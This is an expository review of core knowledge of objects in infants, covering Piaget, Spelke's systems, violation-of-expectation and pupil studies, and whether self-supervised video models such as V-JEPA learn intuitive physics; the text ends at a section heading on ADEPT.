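# Core knowledge of objects, physics and agents in human perception, and whether learned vision systems have it

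## What core knowledge is and what it would mean for a machine to have it

Core knowledge is the hypothesis in developmental psychology that infants start life with a handful of mental systems, each dealing with one sort of thing (objects, agents, places, number and a few more), and that later learning builds on these. Its chief author is the American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Psychologists dispute how much of this knowledge is inborn. The dispute has spread to artificial intelligence, where researchers test whether vision systems that learn from images and video develop the same expectations as infants, and whether they can do so without having them built in.

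A ball rolls across a table, passes behind an upright screen and does not come out on the other side. An adult assumes that it has stopped or hit something and is still behind the screen. If someone lifts the screen and the table is bare, the adult suspects a trick. A five-month-old may or may not understand any of this. Infants cannot say, so psychologists have to infer what they understand from where they look and for how long. A computer program that labels single frames correctly outputs "ball" for the early frames and "screen" for the later ones. But it carries no information from one frame to the next, so it gives no output about the hidden ball that could be right or wrong.

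*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) gives almost this scene as its example of a test for object permanence, the expectation that a thing goes on existing while it is out of sight. A ball that stays behind a screen breaks no law of nature, since it may have stopped there. The event is impossible if the screen lifts to reveal an empty table, or if the viewer can tell that nothing behind the screen could have held the ball.

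### Piaget: the child builds the object

In *The Construction Of Reality In The Child*, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1954) gave the classic account of how infants understand such a scene. He wrote that the concept of an object is "far from being innate" and that the child constructs it little by little. In his account, the young infant lives in a world of "pictures", which the infant can recognise but which come and go unpredictably.

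Piaget distinguished six stages in infants' understanding of objects. In the first two, the infant recognises pictures but does nothing special when they disappear. In the third, things begin to have some permanence, because the infant continues movements such as grasping after losing hold of them, but does not search systematically. In the fourth, the child searches for a vanished object but ignores where it has moved. In the fifth, from about 12 to 18 months, the child treats the object as a lasting individual thing but cannot allow for moves that happen out of sight. The child can picture an absent object and its movements only in the sixth stage, which begins at 16 to 18 months. On this account, the ball behind the screen does not exist for a five-month-old. A child just past the first birthday will look for it there, but will lose it if it rolls on, unseen, to another hiding place.

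At two months, Piaget's son Laurent kept watching the spot by the hood of the bassinet where Piaget's face had been appearing, and clearly expected it to return. Piaget did not count this as evidence that Laurent believed his father still existed when out of sight. In his view, Laurent was continuing an act of looking and did not yet separate what he saw from that act. *Object Concept* (2020), an encyclopedia article, describes the later change as one in which reasoning about objects becomes independent of action. However, a standard that relies so heavily on search risks measuring when infants gain the manual skill to search for objects rather than when they gain the knowledge that objects persist.

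### Spelke's thesis and its six systems

Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, started from a standard she credited to Piaget, by which a creature knows something about its surroundings when it systematically uses that knowledge to infer what it cannot perceive. She disagreed with him about the age at which infants meet this standard, writing that three-month-olds already seem to meet it for physical objects. Her conclusion rests on how long infants look at events, not on what they reach for.

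Her list of systems has grown. In 1994 it had four domains: physics, psychology, number and geometry. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, kept to four and saw hints of a fifth, for telling one's own social group from others. By the time of Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) there were "at least six". Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) gives them as follows:

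- places, meaning how far and in what direction locations lie from one another
- objects, the inanimate bodies that are solid and move continuously
- agents, who cause things to happen and act efficiently towards goals
- social beings, who share attention and emotion with one another and form lasting bonds
- number, in the sense of the rough size of a set
- geometry, which covers the forms by which people and animals recognise kinds of things, perhaps plants above all (the least studied of the six)

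Spelke offers a criterion for core systems, which is needed because the list keeps growing and it could seem that any early ability would be added. A core system is ancient and shared with other animals, appears early, stays the same through life, and runs automatically and without awareness. It also has characteristic limits. For example, infants can track only about three objects at once, and adults can track three or four moving objects. Kinzler and Spelke take this similarity as a sign that the same system is at work at both ages.

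Core knowledge is supposed to lie between perception and belief. Like perception, it works from birth, but it concerns things that nobody perceives directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched. Spelke once attributed infants' understanding of objects to explicit reasoning, but has since written that this was wrong. The Yale psychologist Brian Scholl, in a commentary published with the *Précis*, would place core knowledge closer to perception and asks whether it might be part of vision. The distinction matters for machines because Spelke's thesis is about something that operates below belief, and a chatbot's correct explanation of why hidden objects continue to exist is evidence of explicit belief at most.

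The object system itself comes down to a few principles:

- Cohesion: an object moves as one connected, bounded whole. The ball does not leave half of itself behind when it rolls away.
- Continuity: an object follows one connected path through space and time. The ball cannot get from the left of the table to the right without crossing the middle.
- Solidity: two solid objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time. If there is a brick behind the screen, the ball stops at the brick.
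- Contact: objects affect one another's motion if and only if they touch. A second ball starts to roll when the first strikes it, and stays put when the first halts just short.

In 1994 Spelke counted solidity as part of continuity. Under this principle, a moving object traces exactly one connected path, so a gap in the path is a violation, and so is two objects occupying the same place at the same time. Researchers who test machines usually score continuity and solidity separately. Object permanence doesn't need its own entry because it follows from continuity, since an object whose path has no gaps in time must still exist while it is hidden.

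The list deliberately omits gravity and inertia. In the studies that Spelke reviewed, young infants reasoned in accord with continuity but not with either of these. This surprised her, because infants see things fall all day, whereas continuity is much harder to notice when every eye movement makes objects enter and leave view. She proposed that early knowledge captures the most reliable regularities rather than the most obvious ones. Everyday objects never jump from one place to another, but an unsupported balloon may rise. Tests for machines seldom separate core principles from other physical regularities. Garrido and colleagues, for example, tested gravity, support and inertia alongside object permanence, continuity and solidity. An average score on such a test measures intuitive physics, the wider set of untaught expectations about how things move, fall and collide, and only partly measures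 core knowledge.

### How a network learns from video

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as numbers, and a series of layers transforms them in turn. Engineers choose the arrangement of layers and connections, called the architecture, in advance, and usually set the initial weights at random. Training means running the network on an example, using a formula called the objective to measure how far the output is from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. A computer repeats these steps a very large number of times.

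The frame-labelling program learns from targets that people supply, such as a photograph with the word "ball" attached. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the video itself. The training program hides part of the video and has the network fill it in from the rest. V-JEPA, the network from Meta that Garrido and colleagues studied, learns this way. Its two main parts are an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns video into features, which are lists of numbers that represent stretches of the clip. The predictor uses the features of the visible part to guess those of the hidden part. Because V-JEPA doesn't have to reproduce the missing pixels, training can discard detail that can't be predicted from the clip and keep the rest.

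After training, researchers can run the same encoder and predictor on the ball scene. The predictor predicts the features of the coming frames, and the encoder computes the features of the frames that actually come. Researchers call the distance between the two sets of features the network's "surprise", meaning only a number and not a feeling.

### What "inborn" can mean

The claim that neural networks lack core knowledge often means only that a trained network fails when the ball disappears, which a test can settle. But Spelke's thesis is also about the origins of this knowledge, so it depends on what "innate" means. In *What Babies Know*, Spelke calls a system innate if it is not learned, that is, if it is "present and functional on the infant's first effective perceptual encounters" with the things it applies to. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in another commentary on the *Précis*, objects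 that a capacity can be present at the first encounter and still be learned. A child whose elders have warned her about big snakes already knows about them when she meets her first one, but she learned it. Conversely, a capacity might mature only after several encounters without depending on them. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) calls core knowledge children's "developmental start-up software" and leaves open whether it is inborn or just appears early.

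*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction for machines between innate content, such as a concept of an object, and innate learning machinery. An intermediate possibility is an innate bias that contains no knowledge at first but helps the learner acquire it quickly from early experience.

The strongest claim is that content is inborn, which requires that something in the newborn's brain already represents a bounded, lasting object. Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998), in *Innateness and Emergentism*, located such content in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which correspond to the weights in an artificial neural network. They held that Spelke's claims about physics need this kind of innateness, and they doubted that the cortex has it. They thought the genome was far too small to specify some 10<sup>14</sup>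 connections, and animal experiments had shown that auditory cortex will form a map of the visual field if surgeons redirect the eye's signals to it.

Spelke's case for content starts from what learning about objects requires. To learn that unsupported objects fall, a child must recognize that the thing that lost its support is the thing that fell, so the child must already have some way of picking out objects. Infants seem to do this by cohesion, continuity and contact, and Spelke concludes that a child without these principles could not learn them from objects. The argument is weak where it assumes that a learner could not start any other way. V-JEPA starts with no division of the scene into objects, and after training it detects vanished objects well above chance, though infants may still rely on the principles Spelke describes. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that the success of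 AI in general gives limited direct support to the view that human knowledge comes from experience, but undermines the old argument that knowledge must be inborn because no account of learning could work.

Inborn content also doesn't require a gene for every neural connection. Spelke tentatively suggests that spontaneous brain activity before birth simulates solid, continuously moving bodies, much as activity in the eyes of unborn mice mimics the flow of a scene past a moving animal. A newborn prepared this way would already have the content, but would have acquired it through something like training.

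If core knowledge means inborn content, then ordinary networks lack it more or less by definition, because their weights start out random. Garrido and colleagues tested untrained copies of V-JEPA on IntPhys, a set of paired possible and impossible videos, and the copies scored about 51% on object permanence, where guessing gives 50%. Under this definition, nothing a network learns in training counts as core knowledge, so a designer would have to build knowledge of objects into the model by hand.

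If core knowledge is inborn machinery, the claim that networks lack it is an empirical one. Aw and colleagues describe their own model as a case of "architectural nativism" because its architecture, learning algorithm and procedures for reading out answers are fixed, and it learns the rest. Every network has machinery of some sort, so the claim has to mean that a particular design, given particular experience, does not develop the relevant expectations. That can be true of one network or principle and false of another. The largest V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, and Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge need not be hardwired. But when they tested the properties separately with a smaller version, it beat untrained networks on object permanence and continuity and showed no reliable gain on solidity or collisions. Spelke treated continuity and solidity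 as a single principle in 1994, so what this version learned was not quite that principle.

Aw and colleagues trained a model on 868 hours of video that young children recorded with head-mounted cameras. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which hands push, lift and separate objects. But the model works on pairs of frames less than half a second apart, and the test leaves out object permanence, so the results don't yet show whether the model can keep track of the ball behind the screen.

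The remaining possibility is that core knowledge is an inductive bias that experience fills in. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defines an inductive bias as whatever leads a learner to favour some solutions over others. Every learner needs one because many solutions always fit the data. An infant with the right bias would not know at birth that hidden things persist, but would settle on that idea after a little looking. The infant would prefer it to the rule that things dissolve at one edge of a screen and form again at the other, even though that rule fits what the eye receives just as well. In a network, the initial weights alone can hold such a bias. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks that an earlier round of training has prepared for fast learning. These networks differ from conventional ones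 only in their initial weights, so those weights must somehow encode the bias.

On this reading, a machine lacks core knowledge if it learns too slowly, and the evidence would come from comparing its learning curve with a child's waking hours. Spelke notes that machines surpass people at chess and Go by processing more information than anyone could gather in a lifetime, while infants learn from far less. The comparison is hard to make because training can repeat the same video many times. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property when trained on only 128 hours of distinct video, about two weeks of an infant's life at ten waking hours a day. But the training program replayed those hours until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years.

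## What infants expect of objects and how looking time shows it

Most of what psychologists claim about infants' knowledge of objects comes from timing how long infants look. The usual method, violation of expectation, compares how long they look at a possible event and a closely matched impossible one. If infants look reliably longer at the impossible event, and nothing else about it explains this, experimenters infer that the infants expected something different. Tests of a network's surprise, such as those on V-JEPA, also compare responses to possible and impossible events.

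### The rotating screen

*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) tested object permanence without requiring infants to search for anything. The 21 infants were on average five months and 12 days old. Each sat on a parent's lap facing a small stage. A wooden screen, hinged at its far edge like a drawbridge, lay flat on the stage floor.

The experiment began with habituation, which means showing an infant the same event until the infant loses interest. The screen swung up, over and back through 180 degrees, with nothing behind it. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. Trials continued until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had dropped to half that of the first three, which took about seven trials on average.

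The experimenters then put a bright yellow box behind the screen, let the infant see it, and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the space where the box stood until it lay flat on the other side, then returned to reveal the box undamaged. To create this illusion, the experimenters used a one-way mirror and switched the lights halfway through the movement, so that the infant saw a second, identical stage with no box. They used the same switch during habituation so that any flicker would already be familiar. Two observers who could not see the stage and did not know which event was showing recorded the infant's gaze through peepholes.

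The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004; chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference), even though it repeated the movement that had already bored them and the possible event showed a new, shorter one. Infants who preferred novelty and responded only to the visible movement should have looked longer at the possible event. In a control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same two movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. They had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

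An infant will be surprised by the impossible event only if it expects that the hidden box is still there and that one solid thing cannot pass through another. Surprise is therefore evidence for both expectations, but an infant who isn't surprised might lack either one.

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the test with younger infants and removed the box from the control condition. The table gives the average looking time per trial, in seconds. "Fast" infants are those who habituated within six or seven trials.

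| Infants | Behind the screen | Full 180° rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months | nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, fast | box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow | box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, fast | nothing | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, fast | toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, slow | toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

At four and a half months the effect was large, though there were only 12 infants in each condition. The younger group as a whole had no reliable preference. Baillargeon noticed the difference between fast and slow habituators only after looking at the data, and a split chosen after the fact can easily arise by chance. She therefore repeated the test with 24 new infants, using a Mr. Potato Head instead of the box, and found the same split.

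### What infants expect, and at what age

Before infants can expect an object to behave in some way, they have to see it as one object, even when something nearer covers part of it. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed 16 infants of about four months a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. After habituation, they removed the block and showed either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap where the block had been. If the infants had perceived one continuous rod behind the block, the broken one should seem new to them, and they did look longer at it. Another 16 infants, who had first watched a display in which only the top piece moved, looked equally at the whole and broken rods.

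When the rod stood still, four-month-olds did not seem to see it as one object, even though its two visible ends lined up and had the same colour. This counts against the Gestalt psychologists' view that people are built to see the simplest and most regular shape. At four months, infants seem to use common movement, but not shape or colour, to work out what belongs together. They see stationary objects as whole by about six or seven months.

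Infants also use continuity to work out how many objects there are. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds an object moving behind two narrow screens with a gap between them. In one version, the object crossed the gap. In the other, it went behind the first screen and an identical object came out from behind the second, without anything appearing in the gap. Adults would infer two objects from the second version, and the infants' looking times at later displays of one or two objects suggested that they did too. But when the object went behind a single wide screen and came out at a time that did not fit its speed, the infants gave no sign of thinking it was a different object.

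Evidence that infants expect objects to be solid comes from falling balls as well as rotating screens. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes one such experiment from *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992). Four-month-olds watched an experimenter hold a ball above a gap in a raised surface, put up a screen and drop the ball behind it. The screen was then removed to show the ball on the floor under the gap. In the test, the experimenter dropped either a small ball or one too big for the gap, and both ended up on the floor. Infants looked longer when the ball on the floor was the one too big to have fallen through.

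Spelke's finding that young infants do not expect inertia also came from experiments with hidden moving objects. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that infants of 6 and 10 months expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. Infants of 4 and 6 months did not expect it to keep moving smoothly in the same direction, and infants of 8 and 10 months showed only weak signs of expecting this.

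Even infants' expectations about continuity are incomplete at first. According to Baillargeon, infants of two and a half months use a crude rule that an object is hidden when it is behind something and visible when it is not. If a toy passes behind two separate screens, they expect to see it in the gap. But if a narrow strip joins the screens at the top or bottom, they treat the pair as one screen and expect the toy to stay hidden throughout. At about three months, they start to take account of a break in the screen's lower edge.

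Baillargeon and her colleagues found that infants learn about support in a similar way. At three months, infants expect a box to fall when a hand releases it in mid-air, but they accept almost any contact with a platform as enough support. By about six and a half months, they also consider how much of the box rests on the platform. Such learning can be narrow. In 2001, Susan Hespos and Baillargeon reported that infants of four and a half months look longer when a tall object disappears behind a screen that is too short to hide it. When the object disappears inside a container that is too short, infants do not look longer until they are about seven and a half months old, although the two events look much alike. A single inborn principle would not easily explain this difference. Baillargeon proposes that infants start with general principles and then learn which details matter for one kind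 of event at a time.

Many experiments support the limit of about three objects. Wang and Kibbe (2024) combined 22 experiments on 367 infants aged 10 to 20 months. They found strong evidence that performance collapsed when infants had to remember more than three hidden objects, but only moderate evidence that infants succeeded with three or fewer. Infants who notice when an object vanishes may not notice when one appears from nowhere. In a study by Karen Wynn and Wen-Chi Chiang, eight-month-olds did not look longer when a screen revealed a toy that should not have been there.

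### Why infants look longer before they search

Piaget's infants did not search for covered toys until about nine months, but infants look longer at the rotating screen's impossible event at five months or earlier. Baillargeon and colleagues thought the delay came from difficulty with action. An infant has to move the cloth in order to reach the toy, and Piaget had observed that infants begin to combine actions in this way only at about nine months. Forgetting seemed a less likely explanation, because the box in the impossible event was out of sight for about 10 of every 12 seconds, longer than most search tasks require. Wilcox, Nadel and Rosser (1996), in *Location memory in healthy preterm and full-term infants*, describe a similar view, that infants know where the object is but cannot yet use that knowledge to guide their hands.

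If infants fail to search only because the action is too difficult, those who can perform it should search. Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested this in 1997 by teaching seven-month-olds an action, such as pulling a towel, that brought a toy within reach. The infants performed the action more often when they could see the toy through a clear screen than when an opaque screen hid it. The action was the same in both cases, so its difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. The infants' memory of the hidden toy may have been strong enough to affect where they looked but too weak to make them act. If so, object permanence develops gradually, and different tests will detect it at different ages.

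### Novelty, familiarity and preference

Infants look longer at things for many reasons, including movement and brightness. They often prefer what is new, but an infant who has not finished taking something in may prefer to keep looking at it. The impossible event with the rotating screen repeats the familiar movement, and Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* that this familiarity could explain why infants looked longer at it in the original study.

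They described the time an infant spends looking at a test event with a simple formula:

looking time = *L* ± *S* ± *B* ± *P*

*L* is the infant's general level of looking. The model adds *S* if the screen's rotation has changed since habituation and subtracts it if the rotation is the same. *B* works in the same way for the presence or absence of the box. *P* is the effect of impossibility, which the model adds for an impossible event and subtracts for a possible one. For infants habituated to the 180-degree rotation without a box, the predictions are:

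- impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

The difference between them is 2*P* − 2*S*. Infants will therefore look longer at the impossible event if impossibility attracts them (*P* is positive) or if they prefer the familiar rotation (*S* is negative).

To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of 12 infants, each to a different event, and then tested every infant on four events. Infants habituated to the 180-degree rotation alone looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9, the reverse of the 1985 result, though this difference was not reliable. Infants habituated to the possible event looked at it for 10.4 seconds and at the impossible one for 18.9. Overall, looking seemed to depend on what had changed since habituation, and adding *P* did not improve the model's fit (p = 0.92). In a second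 experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the screen move on three trials beforehand were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation than those who had seen it on seven.

The experiments show that familiarity can affect how long infants look at this display. They are weaker evidence that impossibility has no effect, since a modest effect is easy to miss in small groups of infants. Bogartz and colleagues also explained the 1985 result by dividing their infants into those who preferred novelty and those who preferred familiarity, using the same test trials they wanted to explain. They argued statistically that the two groups differed by more than chance, but only five infants in the critical condition showed the familiarity preference.

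Baillargeon's 1987 control partly answers this. Without the box, neither event is impossible, so under the formula infants should still prefer the familiar rotation. The 4½-month-olds in that condition looked about one second less at the familiar rotation than at the new one, whereas those who saw the box looked 11.5 seconds longer at the impossible event than at the possible one. Familiarity alone cannot explain that gap. It could still play a part if the box distracted infants and slowed their learning about the screen. Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner removed that possibility in 2004 by testing four-month-olds on other hidden-object events without habituation or familiarisation trials. The infants still looked longer at the impossible events.

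Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson ran the rotating-screen experiment with 10-month-olds, whom they habituated to either the long (180-degree) or the short rotation. They replicated the original result, as Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) recount. But the infants also looked longer at the long rotation whichever one they had been habituated to, and longer at any event with a box. The impossible event has both the long rotation and the box, so infants could look longer at it without noticing that it is impossible.

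### Measures other than looking time

Even in a well-matched experiment, looking time can fail to distinguish a broken expectation from mere novelty. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) tested 20 six-month-olds who had repeatedly watched a hand put the same toy behind a screen. In the test, half of the infants saw the hand put a new toy behind the screen, which then came down to reveal that toy. The others saw the hand put the old toy there, but the screen came down to reveal the new one. Both groups looked longer than before, with no reliable difference between them. But the infants who saw the impossible switch looked at their parent 1.9 times on average in the first test trial, up from 0.4 in the last habituation trial. The other group's glances at the parent did not reliably increase. If this holds in larger samples, glances at a parent would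 distinguish a broken expectation from novelty.

Pupils widen when people are surprised or thinking hard, and infants cannot control them, so some researchers hoped that pupil size would settle the argument. Pätzold and Liszkowski showed infants a video of a toy moving into an open doorway, where it either stopped or moved on out of view. A door then closed for two seconds and opened to show an empty doorway. The final picture was the same both times, but was surprising only if the toy had stopped. The pupils of 19 infants aged 18 months were reliably larger after the surprising version. Ten-month-olds did not show this effect. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that younger infants do not automatically keep a hidden object in mind and may do so only when it matters to something they are doing. The 18-month-olds' pupils did not respond when a toy appeared in a doorway that should have been empty,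 which matches the looking-time result at eight months.

In a preregistered study, *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) showed infants of 9 to 10 months sequences of three still pictures that ended in an expected or unexpected outcome. The sequences tested expectations about cohesion, solidity, number and people's actions. Average pupil size did not differ between expected and unexpected outcomes (p = 0.94), and very few alternative analyses gave a significant result. However, a comparison with randomly shuffled data found a slight departure from chance, so Michel and colleagues did not conclude that there was no effect.

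This is weak evidence against infants having these expectations. The researchers tested 65 infants but could use data from only 21, fewer than the 30 they had planned. Fifteen of the 21 also wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity, and recordings from an overlapping group did show a stronger response to unexpected outcomes in all four areas. Still pictures may also be a poor way to test expectations about movement. Pupil studies of younger infants have had mixed results. In one of Jackson and Sirois's experiments, eight-month-olds' pupils widened when a train came out of a tunnel in a different colour.

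Defenders of the method now rely on agreement between several measures. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) cite corroborating evidence from methods other than looking time. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, also review other measures, but acknowledge that their review is "not theory-neutral". The pupil results are a problem for this argument because they are not yet consistent at the ages in dispute.

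### How large the effect is across studies

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds, or about 25%, longer at the first unexpected event than at the first expected one. The standardised effect (the difference divided by the usual spread of the measurements) was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.37. This effect is modest but clearly above zero, and it was positive in 62 of the 76 studies.

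Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which can inflate an average. Kunin and colleagues found signs of this with one statistical test and none with another. Their two corrected estimates were 0.17 and 0.23, so the effect shrank but did not disappear.

They also measured a novelty effect in the same experiments by comparing the last habituation or familiarisation trial with the first expected event, which looked new but broke no expectation. This effect was 0.24, about as large as the effect of an unexpected event. Infants who lost interest faster during habituation responded more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to unexpected events. The effect of unexpected events was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not change reliably with age. If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because those events looked new, the two effects should have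 varied together.

This result also makes it less likely that a preference for the familiar explains the whole literature. If it did, infants who habituate slowly should be drawn most to a familiar-looking impossible event, because they have taken in less. But the effect did not depend on how fast infants habituated, or on whether the unexpected event looked more familiar than the expected one. The analysis also gives little support for treating Baillargeon's split between fast and slow habituators as a general rule.

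The average is weaker evidence about objects than the number of studies suggests, because most of the 76 concern infants' expectations about agents. The set excludes the rotating-screen experiments and the 1992 falling-ball study. Kunin and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies of physical and psychological reasoning, but they had far fewer studies of physical reasoning. They therefore answer the objection that the method measures only noise or novelty, but they do not confirm that a five-month-old understands that a box behind a screen still exists.

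### Whether infants reason about objects or see them

Even if infants do respond to impossibility, they might not be reasoning about it. Bremner, Slater and Johnson, in *Perception of Object Persistence*, looked for the origins of object permanence in perception, and Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025), in *Core Perception*, extended the idea to core knowledge as a whole. Bai and colleagues accept that infants represent objects as lasting and solid, but argue that many of these representations belong to vision and that adults have them too. On this view, an infant sees that the screen's movement is wrong without having to work it out, much as an adult sees that a picture is upside down.

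Bai and colleagues base their case on a review of evidence that adults' visual systems also represent persistence, cohesion, solidity and causal contact. They treat this processing as perceptual because it is fast and automatic, depends on particular sensory input, interacts with other visual processes and is largely unaffected by what the viewer knows. An old demonstration by Albert Michotte and colleagues, which Kellman and Spelke describe, illustrates the last property. People repeatedly saw a broken triangle with its gap covered and then uncovered. Although they knew about the gap, the triangle still looked complete whenever the gap was covered.

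Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, lists several studies in which adults' vision and infants' expectations match in detail. In one, Kristy vanMarle and Scholl asked adults to follow several moving items among identical ones. Adults could do this when the items moved as rigid objects, but did much worse when the items seemed to pour from place to place like a liquid. Infants likewise can keep count of solid objects but have trouble with piles of sand. In another, Brent Strickland and Scholl had adults watch for small changes in objects that repeatedly went into containers or behind screens. Adults noticed changes in width more often than changes in height with containers, but not with screens. Infants also learn to take account of width before height when an object goes into a container. The adults were unaware of the difference, so it is very unlikely to have come from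 deliberate reasoning.

Such specific matches make it likely that infants and adults share some of the same mechanisms, and they are better evidence for this than the general observation that both expect objects to be solid. But they don't show that everything infants do with those mechanisms is perception. The view that infants' expectations come from automatic vision also fits badly with Pätzold and Liszkowski's suggestion that 10-month-olds do not automatically keep hidden objects in mind, although their evidence was a null result from a single measure.

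Two replies to Bai and colleagues question whether the evidence can settle the matter. *"Core perception" cannot ignore issues of conceptual content and functional role* objects that the proposal leaves out what infants' representations are about and what role they play in the rest of the mind. Two people might detect the same impossible event in the same automatic way, while only one could draw a further conclusion from it. *Core perception needs substance, not boundaries* asks why perception and cognition must be sharply divided, and whether research on core physics could instead show how the mind connects them.

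*The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition* argues that infants' representations of objects can be justified or unjustified, as beliefs can, even though they have many of the features of perception. A belief is justified or unjustified depending on how someone came to hold it. Philosophers traditionally say that a perception can justify a belief but is not itself justified or unjustified, so the argument gives a reason not to class these representations simply as perception.

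Infants' behavior after an impossible event bears on this question more directly than their looking time. Michel and colleagues cite research in which infants who had seen an object break one of these rules then explored it more and tested what it could do. An infant who bangs a toy car on the table after seeing it pass through a wall is using what the event showed to choose an action. Vision could still have detected the violation, but the result has reached the parts of the mind that control learning and action.

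## Building expectations about objects into a model

One way to make a program keep track of a hidden ball is to build in a representation of objects. The program keeps a list of objects, each with a position, size and velocity, and an object stays on the list when a screen hides it. This approach resembles some psychologists' view that people predict what objects will do by running rough physical simulations in their heads.

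### Simulation as an account of human judgement

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine". A physics engine is the software that computes how objects fall and collide in a video game. On this account, a person looking at a stack of blocks first forms a slightly inaccurate estimate of where the blocks are. The mind then runs a few simulations, each starting from a slightly different version of that estimate, and averages the outcomes.

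Suppose three cubes, each 10 cm wide, form a stack that leans to the right. The centre of the middle cube is 3 cm to the right of the bottom cube's centre, and the centre of the top cube is 6 cm to the right. The top cube stays on if its centre is less than 5 cm from the middle cube's. The upper two stay on the bottom cube if the point halfway between their centres is less than 5 cm from the bottom cube's centre. The actual distances are 3 cm and 4.5 cm, so the stack just stands. But a viewer who misjudges positions by a centimetre or two might simulate these five stacks (distances are in centimetres from the bottom cube's centre):

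| Simulation | Middle cube | Top cube | Halfway point | Cubes that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | upper two |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | top one |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | upper two |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | none |

Five of the 15 simulated cubes fall, so the viewer's answer is one third and the stack looks unsafe. A simulation from the exact positions would give zero.

In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely 60 towers of ten blocks were to fall. The model's answers correlated with their average ratings at 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), but a simulation without noise reached only 0.64. One delicately balanced tower stood in the noise-free simulation but fell in almost all the noisy ones, and people rated it among the least stable. The same model also predicted which way towers would fall, how heavier blocks changed the outcome, and which blocks would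 drop off a table if someone bumped it. Formulas based on features such as a tower's height matched people's answers less well. From the variation in the answers, Battaglia and colleagues estimated that each judgement drew on about three to seven simulations.

*Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) tested three things that a simulation should get right. First, it should not lose objects. The researchers showed 100 people a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, only one of which contained the right blocks. People chose correctly on an average of 6.3 of 14 trials, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. Even when each wrong picture was missing a block, they were right only 59% of the time.

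A simulation should also keep events in order. In the second experiment, 60 people predicted which of two objects would reach the ground first. They were right on an average of 4.8 of 12 trials, fewer than the six expected from guessing. The researchers had designed these scenes to mislead, so the result doesn't show that people usually get the order wrong. In the third experiment, people rated the chance that a cannonball would hit a sphere and the sphere would land on grass. They rated this an average of seven percentage points more likely than the sphere landing on grass, whether or not it was hit. Someone who counted outcomes across simulations would not regularly make this mistake, because the sphere lands on grass in every run where both events happen.

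These errors are evidence against a complete simulation that tracks every object, but they are consistent with a partial one. Separate evidence comes from *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025), which concluded that people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. If so, people cannot simulate ten blocks falling together, though they might simulate the one that matters most.

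People may also simulate only when doing so takes little computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked 43 students how far a cup of marbles must tilt before one falls out. When a small tilt was enough, people overestimated the angle, as a noisy simulation does. When the cup had to tilt a long way, they underestimated it, and a simple weighted sum of cup shape, marble shape, marble size and filling height fitted their answers better. A model that simulated up to a certain angle and used the sum beyond it matched people better than either method alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is still no strong consensus on which account of intuitive physics is correct. Engineers can use a physics engine whether or not people have one, so its success in a machine is only weak evidence that people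 have one.

### ADEPT: a physics engine that tracks hidden objects

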